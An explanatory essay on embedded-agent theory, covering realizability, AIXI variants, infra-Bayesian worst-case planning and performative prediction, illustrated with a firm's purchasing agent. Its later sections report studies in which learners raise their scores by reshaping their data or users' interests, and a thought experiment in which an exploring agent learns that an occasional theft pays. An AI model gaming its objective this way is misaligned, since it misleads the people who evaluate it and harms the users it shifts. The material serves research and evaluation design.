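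This derivation doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts, whom the learner trusts more as their predictions succeed. They conclude that AIXI, the idealised agent whose hypotheses are computer programs, doesn't really assume that the world is computable. Its predictions come within a fixed distance of those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. However, the bound only compares the learner with its own hypotheses, so it guarantees little if they are all poor.

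### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 1/4 or with probability 3/4, and starts with equal confidence in both. The coin is actually fair. Each head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it triples the odds in favour of 3/4. Each tail divides them by three. After any number of tosses,

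$$\log\frac{P(3/4)}{P(1/4)} = (\text{heads} - \text{tails}) \times \log 3$$

The log-odds therefore move up or down by log 3 at each toss, with equal probability. Such a random walk keeps returning to zero and eventually goes arbitrarily far in both directions. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% probability that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four, which makes the odds at least 81 to 1 and the learner almost 99% sure of a false hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, the probability of being that sure is about 98%. If the tosses continue, the learner will later become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and will keep switching between the two forever.

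The loss bound holds throughout. Over 1,000 tosses, the better of the two hypotheses typically loses about 1,190 bits, and the learner loses at most one bit more. But someone who gave heads a probability of 1/2 every time would lose only 1,000 bits.

Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability, and the coin illustrates several of these problems. The learner's beliefs oscillate. Its probabilities are not calibrated, since when it gives heads a probability of about 3/4, heads come up only half the time. Its estimate of the coin's average is usually close to 1/4 or 3/4, although simply counting the heads would give a figure close to 1/2.

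The endless oscillation depends on a tie between the two hypotheses. If the true probability of heads were 0.51, the log-odds would drift slowly upwards and the learner's beliefs would converge to 3/4, which is wrong by 24 percentage points.

### From predictions to actions

The other items on Demski and Garrabrant's list are hidden variables and causes. Suppose the purchasing agent considers only two kinds of supplier, honest ones that are usually on time and fraudulent ones that usually are not. Like the fair coin, an honest but disorganised supplier could make the agent swing between trusting the supplier and reporting it to the police. Or suppose the agent attributes delays to large orders, when the Christmas rush causes both. Its predictions may be good as long as it orders as the firm always has. But if it splits its December orders into small ones to avoid delays, the parcels will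 still be late.

Unlike a predictor, which sees every outcome it tried to predict, an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. A small predictive loss on those actions doesn't limit how valuable the alternatives could be. Even when the agent gets feedback, the bound doesn't limit how much money it loses. When the coin learner favours a 3/4 chance of heads at odds of 81 to 1, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth 50 cents. After its confidence has swung the other way, it would pay the same price for a ticket on tails.

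According to Demski and Garrabrant, nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability, because all existing results about its actions assume realizability. One result is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is a random draw from its prior, which they consider fairly trivial because it more or less restates AIXI's definition. The other is that a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment in its class. This agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

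Meulemans and colleagues describe a problem with guaranteeing only that an agent will eventually act optimally. Random exploration can lead the agent into a state where nothing it does makes any difference, and where every policy is therefore optimal. For example, a purchasing agent that had lost the firm's entire budget would meet the guarantee.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses predict its percepts and take its actions as given. The most direct way to embed AIXI would be to use a single universal distribution for the whole record, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They note that researchers usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail, and they found that the assumption is partly right.

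In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by giving high probability to the percepts, and in joint AIXI it also gains weight by giving high probability to the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest environment in which actions matter. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI gives this environment some prior probability, so the loss bound limits its total error. For joint AIXI, they prove that along some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole record of rewards, given the actions, falls towards zero, so its total loss has no limit.

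The proof adapts a result about sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The result comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. They remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern, yet on some of these sequences the universal distribution never comes to assign reliably high probabilities to the repeated bits.

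The failure arises because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Suppose it gives 0.70 to the correct bit, 0.01 to the wrong bit and 0.29 to no further bit. Normalising divides the first two numbers by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct bit to 98.6%. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation, joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept converges to one in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. It follows that in the copying environment, the original version's long-run error was to keep assigning probability to the record ending, rather than to a wrong reward.

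*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* gave no rate for this convergence, and part of its proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) derive limits on the normalised predictor's errors in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, where the error on each bit is one minus the probability the predictor gave to the actual bit. If a program of *k* bits generates the entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69*k* plus a constant. If only some bits follow a rule and the others can be anything, the total may have no fixed limit, even when the rule is that the answer is always 0, although it may grow extremely slowly. The sum of the squared errors is limited, but the limit they prove for general rules grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. They also think that the original failure occurs for some versions of the universal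 distribution and not for others.

Wyeth and Hutter caution that their negative result assumes an adversary picks the actions, and that no computer program could generate the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They also doubt that their positive result extends to environments that involve chance. The theorems show that a guarantee can disappear when an agent treats its actions as part of the world, even in an environment simple enough to describe in one line. They give no reason to expect that a real system would miss that a button does what its label says.

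### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

One way to restore realizability is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes worlds that contain the agent. But two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other's simulation of itself. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed solving this with a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. If giving a definite answer would make that answer false, the oracle answers at random. Players of rock-paper-scissors solve a similar problem by choosing each move with probability 1/3, so that a correct prediction of their strategy gives their opponent no advantage.

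With access to such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider environments that contain other agents of its own kind, so its hypotheses again include the true environment. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an algorithm's approximations converge to the answers of one such oracle, given unlimited time. However, the agent still needs unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant add that it therefore knows every consequence of its beliefs, which rules out logical uncertainty. Wyeth and Hutter also say it is unclear how the agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

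Meulemans and colleagues build on this work with an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They prove that a suitable predictor exists for this agent and remains consistent in universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. This solves the problem of the two lists, and the convergence theorem applies. But all the agents have to share one oracle, which in effect computes their agreement in advance. The purchasing agent doesn't share an oracle with its suppliers' pricing software.

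Their agents are also incomputable, and they expect that any practical approximation will probably violate realizability. They consider it an open question whether performance would then get slightly worse or collapse. The remedy therefore works for an ideal agent, but any agent a firm could buy would probably still have the original problem.

Self-prediction can also worsen AIXI's problem with dogmatic priors, because an agent that knows its own habits may treat a departure from them as evidence that its universe has low rewards. For any deterministic environment and policy, Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs under which such an agent would consider that policy its best choice.

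Orseau and Ring's model of space-time embedded intelligence reduces the agent to bits on a tape. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures the agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a designer outside the universe, who selects the agent and places it inside. An embedded agent cannot take that standpoint, so the model doesn't explain how such an agent should reason.

### Planning for the worst case

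Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, does not require a complete description of the world. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst of them:

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

Here Ψ is the set, *f* is the reward, and *E*<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] is the expected reward if μ is the true distribution. (The full theory adds a weight and a constant to each distribution, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.) For example, the statement "at least 95% of approved suppliers deliver what they invoice" corresponds to the set of all distributions that satisfy it. The agent can use this statement without knowing how any supplier works. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value.

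Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this type. In one experiment it repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. The chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and an unknown mechanism could change it at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and some pulled the first arm. This choice of Bayesian agents favoured the infra-Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all permitted pairs equally likely would also pull the second arm.

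The trap experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes reduces the agent's reward by 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse possibility instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

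| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with the wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian. The arms there differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm 99 times. The regret figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which, in risky worlds, each pull of the higher-reward arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If so, an agent that always avoided that arm would lose 40 in a safe world, and one that always pulled it would lose 960 in a risky world. Avoiding that arm is better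 on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky.

The experiment does not test an agent whose hypotheses exclude the truth. The Bayesian that expected 1% of worlds to be risky gave the true world a prior probability of 0.5%, because it also did not know which arm was which. Its total predictive loss could therefore exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most 7.6 bits, but its catastrophe rate was still 65%. This illustrates how little the loss bound protects an agent, since a single surprise can add few bits to the loss and still greatly reduce the reward.

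Aryal and colleagues limited their agent to small problems without changing states, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Someone would also need to choose the purchasing agent's set of distributions. A set that is too narrow may exclude the true distribution, and one that is too wide may make buying nothing the safest policy.

### Never finishing learning

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) accept that the agent's model will always be too small. They formalize the view that such an agent should keep adapting to the part of the world it currently faces instead of settling on a final answer.

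Lewandowski and colleagues give Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable world. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of the grid could in principle run a learning agent. The grid is always larger than the patch, so there is no need for the arbitrary limit that earlier work on this problem placed on the agent's memory.

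One paper proposes that an agent in a world larger than its model should maximise its "interactivity", which is how much shorter the shortest program that generates its future behaviour becomes when given access to its past behaviour. The score is high if the behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. The second result comes largely from the choice of objective. The practical version compares the learning agent's prediction errors with those of a frozen copy, so a frozen agent scores zero by definition.

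In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, neural networks observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones achieved more of it, while the performance of deep networks with a common nonlinear component collapsed. The researchers speculate that sustained interactivity indicates an ability to learn other tasks, but the experiment had no outside world in which to test this. For the firm, constant learning would also make the test record less informative, because the record describes the agent only as it was when tested.

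### The evaluator is embedded too

These theories are about agents, but testers are also embedded in the world, so we can reasonably infer that the theories apply to them too. A test suite is the tester's limited model of the world. Its hypotheses are the simulated markets that the firm might build, and they don't include the real market, which contains the firm, its agent and every supplier's opinion of both.

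The loss bound is then less useful to the firm than to an agent that is already at work. Suppose the firm builds four simulated markets, gives them equal weight and uses the mixture to forecast the outcomes of live orders. Its forecasts will lose at most two bits more than those of the best simulation. But the firm learns which simulation is best only as the live outcomes arrive, and it wanted to know beforehand whether to connect the agent to a bank account. Testing thousands of orders in each simulation would show how the agent behaves there, but not which simulation resembles the real market.

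The firm could follow the infra-Bayesian approach and report the worst result. If the agent's failure rates in the four markets were 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 1.5%, the firm would report 1.5% instead of the average of 0.5%. This would keep the firm from giving too little weight to the worst of its four markets, but it wouldn't account for a fifth kind of market that the firm hadn't thought of.

The comparison between testers and agents is imperfect, partly because testers have some advantages. The firm can restart its simulation, run the same agent through the same week a hundred times and change one detail at a time, whereas an embedded agent has only one history. The firm's task is also narrower, since its simulation only has to get the harmful orders right.

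### Do wrong models matter in practice?

People often succeed with wrong models. Drivers reach their destinations using road maps that leave out nearly every object along the route. Demski and Garrabrant themselves observe that humans are used to shorthands and approximations. If practical learners do well without realizability, its absence may matter only to people who want to prove theorems.

Some theory supports this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. This coin is not among the hypotheses of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI relies. The method still succeeds because its hypotheses include coins with every rational probability of heads, and some of these are arbitrarily close to the true probability.

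The learner with the fair coin needs much less than that. Suppose it adds a third hypothesis, that the probability of heads is 0.48, and gives all three equal weight. Its model is still wrong, but it will settle on 0.48. Over 1,000 tosses, that hypothesis loses on average about 1.2 bits more than the true probability would, and the learner loses at most 1.6 bits more than the hypothesis. With only the original two hypotheses, the learner's excess loss was about 190 bits. A wrong model can therefore be adequate if it includes something close to the truth.

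However, a model can be close to the truth in predictive loss and still be far from it in ways that matter to the user. In the trap experiment, suppose a model puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per pull when it is really 1 in 100. This error adds about 0.05 bits per pull to its average predictive loss, a quarter of what the original coin learner loses per toss by being sure of a wrong hypothesis. But the model overestimates the arm's value by almost 10 points per pull, when the arm's reward is otherwise at most 1. Predictive loss depends on how often an event occurs and the probability the model gave it, but not on how much damage the event does. A purchasing agent could likewise predict prices and delivery dates very well while badly underestimating the rate of fraudulent bank details.

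Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while using mistaken concepts of what an agent is. They mostly avoid linking their puzzles to specific failures. They do not claim that a lack of realizability will cause AI systems to fail, and they write that they are not imagining problems caused by real systems being "bad at world-modeling." They maintain that embedded agents have to solve problems different in kind from approximating an ideal Bayesian, but they do not measure how often this gets practical systems into trouble.

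The firm therefore can't derive a failure rate for its purchasing agent from their theory. The theory does explain why the firm can't appeal to a general theorem that the agent will learn what it needs to know. Other systems have succeeded with imperfect models, which is encouraging, but the firm can't infer from their success whether this agent's model is accurate about the few orders that could do serious harm.

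## What happens when an agent's own choices or deployment change its environment?

Even a purchasing agent with an excellent model of its suppliers must also account for its own effect on them. What a supplier charges next month may depend on what the agent buys this month, or on what the supplier expects it to buy. To choose well, the agent needs to know how the world would respond to each of its options. The firm needs to know how the market will respond to the agent in order to predict its live failure rate. Classical decision theory assumes this knowledge, but it is hard even to define for an embedded agent.

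### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use this five-and-ten problem to show how hard it is to write a rule that reliably gets the ten if the agent knows its own behaviour.

The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Suppose the agent already knows that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so for any outcome *B*,

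$$P(B \mid \text{five}) = \frac{P(B \text{ and five})}{P(\text{five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The agent therefore can't work out what it would have gained by taking the five. The firm's reweighting fails for the same reason when some live orders are of a kind that never appears in the test. This agent still takes the right bill, but an agent that reasons by formal proof can take the wrong one.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and that of its small universe. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets *x*, and if it takes the ten it gets *y*". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

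1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is true as well, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if one can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then one can prove *P*. So *P* does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

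The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten is worth nothing, but that proof depends on the fact that it takes the five. More thinking time doesn't help, because each step in the reasoning is valid.

Several repairs help a little. The agent could look for the shortest proofs first. This gets it the ten in this simple universe, but in one that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be the shortest. The agent could also allow for some uncertainty about its own actions, since no agent knows its hardware perfectly. This removes the division by zero, but the resulting estimate can still be useless. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it keeps turning left.

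A more promising fix is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take every action occasionally and at unpredictable moments, so that it learns from experience. But the agent learns only what happens when the action comes as a surprise. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores this way applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable to the agent, even though the interviewer would reject an applicant who stole habitually.

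Demski and Garrabrant note that people easily choose the right bill, and they don't expect intelligent machines to choose the wrong one. They take the puzzle to show that an agent inside the world has no ready-made function from actions to outcomes. The person posing the problem has one, because posing it means removing the agent from the world and leaving a hole that other agents could fill. The firm's testers have such a function for their simulated market but not for the real one.

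### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine learning has a simpler version of this problem, which researchers can formalize and sometimes solve. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative, a term from the philosophy of language for sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Distribution shift that a system causes by its own deployment is called model-induced shift.

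Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution of ordinary machine learning with a distribution map, *D*(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of a model, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

*Z* is a case drawn from that distribution and ℓ is the loss. The model appears in both the loss and the distribution, but a conventional test varies it only in the loss.

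Suppose the purchasing agent announces every Monday what it expects to pay for a case of paper, so that other departments can plan. Suppliers read the forecast too, and charge more when it is higher. With no forecast the price averages $10, and with a published forecast of θ dollars it averages 10 + 0.5θ dollars. On past prices, a forecast of $10 is unbiased and has the lowest mean squared error of any constant forecast. Once the firm publishes it, the average price rises to $15, so the forecast is $5 too low on average.

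The natural response is to retrain on the new prices. That gives a forecast of 15, which moves the average price to 17.5. The next forecasts are 17.5, 18.75 and so on, converging to 20, where the forecast equals the average price. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable because it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining no longer changes it.

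A performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. If the spread of prices around their average has a fixed variance σ², the risk in this example is

$$PR(\theta) = \sigma^2 + (10 + 0.5\theta - \theta)^2 = \sigma^2 + (10 - 0.5\theta)^2$$

This is lowest at θ = 20, so the stable and optimal forecasts coincide here, but in general neither property implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same example can be told about a supplier's punctuality. Suppose good suppliers deliver on time with probability 70% and bad ones with probability 30%. Suppose also that publishing a score pushes these probabilities further apart, because suppliers with high scores give the firm priority and those with low scores stop trying. If the score is 50% + θ for good suppliers and 50% − θ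 for bad ones, the real probabilities become 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ.

| Forecast | Score for good suppliers | Their actual punctuality | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted before release | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal score is exaggerated. It is off by more than six percentage points for the good suppliers, but the exaggeration makes deliveries more predictable, and that gain outweighs the error.

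Low performative risk doesn't mean that deploying the model was a good idea. In the paper-buying example, the firm ends up with an unbiased forecast but pays twice as much for its paper. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model, so the framework cannot define the effect of deployment.

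For the same reason, accuracy in live use can make a model look better or worse than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients are likely to die, and doctors may respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. The other predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and staff respond with extra care that may keep them at home, so the model appears less accurate the more readmissions it helps prevent.

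### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, and the theorem requires it to be above zero, which makes the loss strongly convex. Retraining moves the model towards the best fit for the current data, but the data respond to the new model and the best fit changes. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which the theorem's condition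 keeps below 1.

For the price of paper, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the forecast's distance from 20 should at least halve each time. The distances are 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. If suppliers raised the price by $1.20 for each extra dollar in the forecast, the condition would fail, and the forecasts would go from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep rising.

Perdomo and colleagues show that each assumption is necessary by constructing a case where retraining never settles without it. They also describe an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, much as the road builders in the previous section make every map they see wrong. No stable forecast exists, and the best one is one half, which is always off by one half.

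The theorem also covers few of the systems that firms now buy, because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) redefines the distribution map so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense for the paper-price forecast, since suppliers can read the forecast but not the network's parameters.

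Checking stability is comparatively easy. The firm deploys a model, collects the resulting data and sees whether retraining on it changes the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to certify, because it requires comparing the model with every alternative on the data that each alternative would have produced. If the firm knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it, it could run both checks before release. Otherwise it has to deploy a model to learn each point on the map.

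### Learners that change their own data

Making deliveries more predictable raised the optimal supplier score. A learning system might discover such a strategy without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when this happens. Its example is a news recommender that a developer scores on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what users like, or by changing who the users are and what they like.

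An incentive can exist without affecting the learner. A recommender that updates only on the immediate click gets no feedback on how its choices affect later users, so the incentive to change those users stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests of whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal this incentive.

In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are zero and zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. In the second, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

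| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to optimize only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that it was optimizing for future rewards.

Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, but population-based training often did when the population was large. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner is still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate earlier are doing better at selection, so their behaviour spreads.

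Cooperation also occurred without selection over a longer period. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, continued to cooperate about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no population to select from. If the previous move were random, defecting would look better by half a point. But a learner that seldom changes its behaviour mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, which biases its estimates in favour of cooperation.

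Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. This brought the results of both tests close to the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. Context swapping did not work well in their simulated news service, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and what users saw affected their loyalty. Population-based training made that recommender more accurate sooner, and also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%; among weaker ones, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did.

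These experiments used tiny learners in environments designed to contain the incentive, so they establish a mechanism but give little evidence of how common it is. A firm could recreate the mechanism by accident, however. Suppose it runs twenty configurations of the purchasing agent, each with its own suppliers, and every month replaces the four with the most failures with copies of the four with the fewest. One configuration is so curt with new and disorganised suppliers that most of them stop dealing with it. If their share of its orders falls from 10% to 1%, then with the figures from the earlier example its failure rate drops from 0.59% to 0.149%, and the firm would copy it even though it handles neither kind of supplier any better.

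### Environments that respond to a policy

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the environment responds to what the learner did. People, markets and other programs can also respond to what they expect an agent to do. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style. The environment then depends on the agent's whole policy, including the actions it would take in situations that never arise.

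A card game in Demski and Garrabrant's survey makes the difference easy to calculate. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Once she sees a low card, showing it seems best because it costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. A policy of showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents. A purchasing agent that mentions its budget only when the budget is tight has the same problem, because sellers can infer from its silence that it can pay more.

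The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if an accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and is empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000, and agents that take both average $11,000.

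Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what value-based learners do in such environments. These learners, which include Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and favour the highest. Bell and colleagues prove that they cannot converge to a policy unless it is ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable. If the predictor expects it, the million is in the box, and taking both would pay $1,000 more. A learner that usually takes one box and occasionally explores will observe exactly that, and will drift towards taking both, like the applicant who learned from random thefts that stealing pays. (Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent takes the one box.)

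Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it, and so never settles. For example, suppose sellers anticipate where the purchasing agent will shop, and the lower price is always in whichever of two marketplaces it is less likely to visit. Choosing each with equal probability is ratifiable, because neither is then better. But a learner that always visits whichever marketplace it estimates to be better will keep switching.

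An exact prediction of this sort may not require exceptional intelligence. A supplier with access to the same language model could run it privately to find the highest price it accepts before quoting a price. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, formalizes environments like this, which simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour.

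This limits what the firm can learn by varying single orders. If the agent pays one invoice late, the supplier may not react, and the record will show a small saving. If it regularly pays late, suppliers may demand payment in advance. To find out whether they would, the firm would have to run the policy long enough for suppliers to expect late payment.

### Benchmarks that go stale

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That assumption is doubtful in a market where other buyers and sellers also use agents and keep changing them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a reservation-booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens compete for the same scarce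 slots, everyone expects faster replies, and the other agents have changed their strategies, but the test result still reflects the earlier marketplace. Reid and colleagues regard this as a performative effect because deploying agents helps change the conditions that a later test would have to reproduce.

Their booking agent is hypothetical, and they write that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their own infrastructure at scale. But they cite a finding that suggests movement in that direction. MCP servers connect agents to outside services, and the share of tools on these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

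Existing benchmarks would reveal little about such changes. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of systems with several language-model agents, examined 44 works on benchmarks. In 42 of them, the participating agents are fixed before the test begins, and the other two let a single administrator add a limited number during the run, so none shows how an agent copes when unfamiliar agents join on their own.

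Some tests become outdated for reasons unrelated to the agent being tested. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years. It predicts that current sets of security problems will also become outdated as developers patch the software and train models on the published problems. Training on those problems is a kind of feedback, since publishing the test changes the systems that are later tested on it.

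Reid and colleagues recommend updating test environments regularly and comparing the agent with a fixed internal baseline to tell whether the agent's behaviour has drifted. The baseline helps the firm separate changes in the agent from changes in its environment, but it can't replace the updates. An unmodified agent could score the same on the firm's 1,000 simulated orders every month while its live failure rate doubled.

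### When the effect is small enough to ignore

Many systems hardly affect their surroundings. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medicine. If each extra dollar in the forecast of paper prices raised the average price by one cent instead of fifty, a forecast of 10 would be wrong by ten cents after release, and retraining would settle at about 10.10. The firm could reasonably ignore that error. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar but more general result. When the loss is strongly convex and doesn't react too sharply to changes in the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity ε.

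How strongly an environment responds to an agent depends on scale and time as well as on the model. A model that buys 200 items a day for one firm is unlikely to move the price of paper, but it might if half the market used it. Suppliers also need time to notice a new buyer's habits, so a test result may hold for the first week but not for the third month.

A small shift can also matter a great deal if it affects the harmful orders. Suppose the agent's failure rate at launch is 0.05%, below the limit of one in 1,000. Fraudsters then learn that the firm has replaced its clerks with software and target an extra 0.2% of its orders, and half of these attempts succeed. The failure rate triples to about 0.15%, which is above the limit. An analyst who judged the shift by its average size would call it negligible, because the other 99.8% of orders are unchanged and average prices and delivery times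 barely move.

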